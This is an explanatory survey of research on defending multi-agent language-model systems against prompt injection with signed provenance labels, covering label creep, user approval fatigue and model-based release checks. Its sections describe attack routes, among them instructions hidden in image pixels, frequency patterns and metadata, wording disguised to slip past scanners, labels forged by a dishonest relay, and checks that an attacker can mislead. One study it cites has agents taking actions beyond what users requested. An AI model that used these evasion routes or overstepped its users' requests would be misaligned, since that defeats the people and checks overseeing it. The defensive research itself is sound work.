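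Yocam and colleagues switched off each part of the defense in turn and tried three attacks: the ordinary attack, one that swapped labels in this way, and one in which a dishonest relay changed an untrusted label to trusted before sending it to a checker in another system.

| | Ordinary attack | Swapped label | Label forged by a relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defense | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
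| No signatures | Blocked | Blocked | Leaked |
| No ledger | Blocked | Leaked | Blocked |
| No labels on decoded text | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| No check before critical calls | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

The relay column also shows why the researchers' baseline, a simple taint tracker running inside one program, failed there. The tracker doesn't sign its labels, and the remote checker can't consult the first system's memory, so the checker has to accept whatever label the relay presents.

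The paper equates this baseline with the "no signatures" row, which seems too generous to the baseline. The paper also says the baseline trusts the labels that agents present, so it should accept a swapped label as well.

The table omits the most important case for separate organizations, a swapped label sent to a remote checker. By the paper's reasoning, this attack should succeed because the signature would be valid and the checker would have no ledger in which to find the missing source.

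### What the tests of the full defense measured

The main test used 24 payloads. The researchers hid instructions in three carriers (an image's pixels, its frequency patterns and its metadata) and disguised the wording in eight ways.

| Defense | Attacks that leaked secrets |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Keyword scanner | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Pattern-matching scanner | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
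| Taint tracker in one program | 0 of 24 |
| Decode-time provenance binding | 0 of 24 |

The scanners read the decoded text and missed five of the eight disguises with every carrier. The researchers chose the disguises to defeat scanners, so the 62.5% doesn't show how scanners do in general. The 100% also doesn't show how often a current agent would obey, because the agents ran on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The layer's decision doesn't depend on the model or the wording, so the zero mainly confirms that the software applied its rule correctly.

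The test of legitimate work was smaller still, with only three tasks. The defense blocked one of them, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. Yocam and colleagues then added a form of endorsement they call trusted promotion, in which a person or a policy approves a particular decoded value and the layer logs the approval. All three tasks then succeeded, so the reported rise from 67% to 100% reflects a single payment. An unapproved attack from the same decoder remained blocked.

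Promotion could let an attack through if the reviewer is careless. The layer labels a tool's result as a whole, so it can't mark only part of it as trusted. If a scanned invoice contains both a number and a planted sentence, the reviewer needs to notice the sentence before approving the result.

Creating and checking a signature takes about 17 microseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for a decoding call. Tracing a request through the ledger takes longer as its history grows, reaching 6.6 milliseconds for a chain of 1,000 records.

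### Labels between organizations

The guarantee holds only if the trusted layer handles every tool call and every message. If Planner sends a paraphrase of the hidden instruction by another route, the ledger has no record of it. A company can impose one layer on its own agents, but the broker and the firm that runs Mailer may not want their calls to pass through a competitor's software.

Signatures are easier to share than the ledger, which would show outsiders what the company's agents had been reading. The version that Yocam and colleagues tested uses one secret key both to sign and to check, so any firm that could check a label could also forge one. For separate hosts, they suggest public-key signatures, which would let Mailer's firm check Planner's labels without being able to create them.

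Even a genuine label may mean something different to its recipient. If supplier B gave Reader access to a private repository containing its price list, GitHub's server would label the file trusted because only B's collaborators can change it, but the user's company has no reason to let those collaborators direct Mailer. Confidentiality labels are also hard to interpret from outside. GitHub marks the data "private", and the client has to look up who may read it when the data is about to be sent elsewhere. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, listing a repository's collaborators requires permission to change the repository, which an outside firm would probably lack.

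Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, note that an agent connecting the MCP and A2A protocols also has to reconcile their two models of trust. None of the three MCP security benchmarks they compared tests for attacks that exploit the differences between those models.

Several groups have proposed parts of a solution:

- *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* proposes that the network verify a message's source and attach the result as a label, which the receiving agent then carries into its memory and checks before a protected action. An agent that needs data from a certain class of source could also use that requirement to decide which messages to admit.
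- *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature could justify a less restrictive label, for instance on technical documentation from an authenticated maintainer.
- GitHub and OpenAI employees have drafted SEP-1913, which would add trust and sensitivity annotations to MCP. The Model Context Protocol blog lists four competing or related proposals.
- Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal for labels and policies, based on its `_meta` prototype. It has also released a gateway that adds labels to the results of existing servers.

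None of these is a standard yet. The Model Context Protocol group that discusses annotations lists SEP-1913 as a draft. The protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to October 2026, contains nothing on trust or sensitivity labels.

A standard format would let Mailer's scaffold read Planner's label but wouldn't tell it whether to believe the label. A cautious receiver can combine the label that a message claims with a label of its own for the sender:

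ℓ(received) = ℓ(claimed) ⊔ ℓ(sender).

If the broker claims that a job has the label {user}, Mailer's scaffold records {user, broker}. A dishonest sender can then make its message more restricted, but never less restricted than the receiver's trust in that sender allows. Even a genuine job from a distrusted broker won't be trusted unless it carries a signature from someone Mailer's firm does trust. If the firm trusts Planner's company, it still depends on that company to have included supplier B in the label.

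## What labeling costs in blocked work

A join can add restrictions to a label but can't remove any. As agents read more text and pass it on, restrictive labels spread to messages that have little to do with the originally labeled text, and the policy starts to block legitimate work. Security engineers call this label creep. Zhong and colleagues point out that it happens even inside one agent, because any item in the agent's history could influence its next tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the extreme case, label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

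### A count with eight calls

Suppose a task needs eight tool calls, and eight workers make one call each, in order. Call 2 reads a web page, and only call 5 needs the result.

In one arrangement, every worker sends its result to a hub, which forwards its whole context to the next worker. Call 1 happens before any agent reads the page, so it stays T. Call 2 brings in untrusted text, and the hub's context is U from then on. Seven of the eight calls, 2 through 8, are therefore U.

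In another arrangement, workers send results directly to each other. The worker that read the page sends its result only to the worker making call 5, so only calls 2 and 5 are labeled U. Something trusted must start the other calls, such as ordinary code working through a list that existed before call 2.

A restrictive label blocks an action only when the action fails a policy check. If calls 3 to 7 only look up public information, they go ahead in both arrangements. If call 8 sends an email, a strict policy blocks it in the hub arrangement, even though the email is unrelated to the page.

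### How the shape of a network affects label creep

Gregory and colleagues measured this effect in November 2026 using simulated agents without a language model. The simulation generates random tasks, divides the tool calls among the agents and tracks two labels, for low and high sensitivity. An agent that receives highly sensitive data must keep the high label for the rest of the task.

For a task τ on a network G, they define utility loss as

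L(τ, G) = (calls with the high label) / (all calls).

The count includes the calls that bring in sensitive data as well as those that run after their agent has received some. In the eight-call example, the loss is 87.5% with the hub and 25% with direct links. Since part of the loss is unavoidable, the researchers also calculate the excess over an ideal network G_min, which has exactly the links that the task needs:

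L_excess(τ, G) = L(τ, G) − L(τ, G_min).

The hub's excess in the example is 62.5 percentage points.

Most of the tests used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each. The ten network shapes were the ideal network, a mesh linking every agent to every other, a star with a central hub, a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks. With five tool-calling agents and four sensitive calls, the excess loss was about 5 points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh did as well as the ideal network. Denser networks generally lost less, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between utility loss and the share of possible links present. The correlation covers only nine networks, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

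The star's 5 points are far below the 62.5 in the example. One reason is that the simulated hub can start an unrelated call without passing on any context. Planner can't do this after reading Reader's report, because its model writes each new assignment with the report in its prompt. The simulation therefore probably understates label creep around an agent like Planner. Another reason is that even the ideal network loses at least 20% when four of the 20 calls are sensitive, and at least 50% when ten are.

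Using more agents reduced the loss, since each agent's separate context helps contain a label. But it also adds links to monitor, from 10 in a mesh of 5 agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the loss, but it increased the excess loss in the less connected networks because the ideal network benefited even more.

The study models confidentiality, but the same calls would end up with the restrictive label if the sensitive calls were web fetches. A secret label mainly stops data from leaving, while an untrusted label can also block an internal action such as deleting a file. Untrusted sources may also be harder to group under one agent. A company could give its payroll database to a single agent, but strangers' text arrives in web pages, emails, shared documents and comments.

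Adding links to reduce label creep can weaken integrity, because each link that lets messages bypass a hub also gives a self-replicating prompt another route. A mesh might have the least label creep and still be the worst network for containing such a prompt, unless the scaffold also enforces a rule on messages.

### Tasks that have to act on untrusted text

When an untrusted label reaches an action, better network design can help only if the action doesn't depend on the untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. Here the action does depend on the email, which has to determine whether the agent adds anything and at what time.

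The strict FIDES rule blocks this because the time comes from an untrusted email. *SPA* would also treat the decision as untrusted, because it gives every step inside an if-statement the label of the condition. Even an event with a fixed title and time would be labeled U if the agent added it only because the email was a meeting request.

Zhong and colleagues ran RTBAS on the AgentDojo benchmark without attacks and skipped any call that broke the policy, with no option to ask the user. Across the whole benchmark, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. The two versions completed only 22% and 33% of the messaging tasks, respectively. Many of these tasks involve reading a website and acting on what it contains, which the researchers consider inherently unsafe without the user's confirmation.

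Some outside text is useful because it contains instructions. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool. They also describe an agent that, while summarizing a bug report, finds that the report depends on another and decides to summarize both. They distinguish a helpful adjustment from an injection by where the new text came from and how much it changes the task. A label records only the text's origin, so the system needs another way to judge how much the task has changed.

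Clearing the agent's context before the next task would remove the untrusted text, but also what the agent had learned. The alternative is to relax the label. Endorsement would let the agent treat the email's contents as trusted when adding a meeting. If the agent also had to send the user's free hours to the email's sender, it would need declassification. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure, and call this the deepest open problem in the area.

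### Asking a person

The simplest way to relax a label is to ask the user. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish between asking the user to approve an action and asking the user to endorse data before the agent reads it. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks, each requiring an action that the policy allows only in a trusted context. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten separate actions. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can do all ten tasks after one interruption.

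One endorsement can cover many requests. If the email had included an eleventh item requesting the contact list, the user's click would have approved that too, and the system would not have asked the user about it later. Approving each action separately gives the user a chance to notice the request, though by the eleventh prompt the user may no longer be reading closely.

The timing of an endorsement matters too. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data influenced the decision to make it, and the result stays U. Otherwise, supplier B's page could lead Planner to request an endorsement of that same page. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built, asks for an endorsement when it opens hidden text, before its model reads any of it. They left out declassification because whether to release a secret depends heavily on the situation, and they think approving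 a particular message accounts for this better.

They also argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of labels. Researchers tend to compare an undefended agent that can do anything with one that obeys a policy and never asks for approval. But many real agents already ask before every consequential action, and labels can make some of those questions unnecessary. The table shows their results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five runs. The approval counts cover only completed tasks.

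| Agent | Approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | With at most one per task | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Same agent with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

With labels and good planning, the agent finished more tasks and asked roughly one-seventh as many questions, but this result depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES. It completed more tasks overall but fewer without approval. On some tasks, Prudentia also used several times as many input tokens as FIDES, though most were cached and so cost less.

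Zhong and colleagues counted unnecessary confirmation requests in their 37 tests of accidental leaks. An agent that always asked for confirmation asked needlessly in 11 of them. RTBAS asked needlessly in three with the language-model screener and six with the attention screener. With either screener, it also failed to ask in four cases where it should have.

### What people approve

These counts measure how often a label system interrupts the user. They don't show how well the user decides, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. That assumption is generous given approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

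Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the company changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

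The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts. But the early figure is still a problem for label systems, because Prudentia's main advantage is that it rarely prompts users, and testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five in six dangerous commands.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives more direct evidence that fewer questions don't guarantee better answers. In the study, 113 participants without a professional software background each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.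 A third group had a model review the actions for them.

The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for the group that decided on each action, but it let through about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with about 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when asked. Yan warns that the groups differed in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The agent also started these actions itself, without an attacker. Still, a label policy that falls back on asking the user works like an "ask" rule and could have the same weakness.

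Better approval prompts might help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. A label system can show users more useful information. For example, Mailer's prompt could state that the recipient's address came from supplier B's website. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing this kind of information but leave the design of such prompts to future work.

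Users seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may disagree with plans more often, but the gap is also consistent with users paying more attention when they are asked about a whole task before it starts, while they still remember what it is for.

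### Letting through only a value in a fixed format

When an agent needs only the meeting time from an email, a quarantined model can return just the time, and a policy can allow the agent to act on it, as with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES. This is a limited form of endorsement, granted in advance for values of a certain type. Without that endorsement, the value keeps the email's label. *SPA* takes this stricter approach so that an attacker can't make text trusted by passing it through the quarantined model.

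*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) sketches a calendar agent along these lines:

1. A quarantined agent reads the email thread and writes a list of the times the other person has suggested. The list has no free text.
2. An agent with access to the user's calendar reads the list and chooses a time.
3. This agent inserts other details of the meeting through a variable that it can't read.
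4. A separate agent, isolated from the quarantined one, writes the reply.

The task requires the first step, because the calendar agent couldn't consider the other person's preferences if it received nothing from the thread.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) specifies the formats more fully. Its quarantined model can return a yes or no, a number within a set range, a date, or one item from a fixed list. The next table applies such formats to the email.

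| What the agent needs | Format | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a meeting request | Yes or no | Add a false meeting or hide a real one |
| Start time | A time in the next 60 days | Give the wrong time |
| Length | 15 to 240 minutes | Block out half a day |
| Person to invite | One of the user's contacts | Invite the wrong colleague |
| Title | Free text | Leave an instruction in the calendar |

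The title is the most dangerous field. Even if the agent copies it without reading it, another agent may read it in the calendar later. The scaffold would have to store the email's label with the title or use a standard title, such as "Meeting from email".

For the other fields, the format limits how many bits an attacker can send, as it did with Reader's prices. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports and receives one of three possible words. Each call therefore carries at most about 1.6 bits, as long as its timing and any failures reveal nothing more. A list of times has no such limit unless someone caps its length.

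Even a few bits can do harm. If one of the three words makes the agent wake an engineer at night, a hostile page can cause that, so the developer has to make sure that every permitted answer has a tolerable result. *L3M* warns that the protection also disappears if the agent opens the page itself.

Fixed formats don't suit every task. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that the quarantined model has to compress a large amount of text without knowing everything the other agent knows. If an email says that a meeting depends on a contract arriving first, a date field can't record that condition.

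*Untrusted Content Masking* lets the agent request free text when the fixed formats aren't enough. The user sees the agent's question, the untrusted source and the proposed answer, and can approve, reject or edit the answer. Asking the user to review one answer is much better than asking whether to trust a whole email, but it still relies on the user to notice a planted sentence.

### Letting software relax the label

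In automatic declassification, a program, often another language model, leaves the restricted text in place and judges whether the output is safe to release. Permissive propagation instead regenerates the output without the restricted text to give it a less restrictive label.

In FlowSeal, the defense by Shim and colleagues, the model that makes this decision outputs only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could reveal something about the protected records.

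*GIF* (2026) gives the model more evidence. It labels individual tokens and estimates how strongly each labeled token influenced the action. In its tests, the model sees these estimates and other evidence, then answers Allow or Deny. It could in principle accept a meeting time from an email and reject a payment address from the same email. A simpler policy could block any action if a labeled token's estimated influence on it was above a threshold, but that would block the calendar task, in which the email is supposed to have a strong influence.

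Letting a model make the decision brings back the weakness that enforced labels were meant to avoid, since an attacker may be able to mislead the model. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a check that is right 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

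An automatic check may do better than a tired person. Claude Code's auto mode decides whether a risky action should go ahead without the user, which is similar to deciding whether to relax a label. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that testers saw. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the total to just 943.

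Deliberate attacks are a harder test for the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it in response. In another evaluation, none of 720 injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But attacks on Claude models without the check succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so that evaluation is weak evidence of what the check adds.

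*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a more cautious use of such models. A classifier can veto an action or refer it for further review, but it can't authorize a release. Each release covers one exact action and works only once, like an approval in Maloyan and Namiot's gate. A misled classifier therefore can't release anything the labels blocked. But the classifier can't reduce the amount of blocked work either, because someone still has to approve each release or write a rule that permits it.
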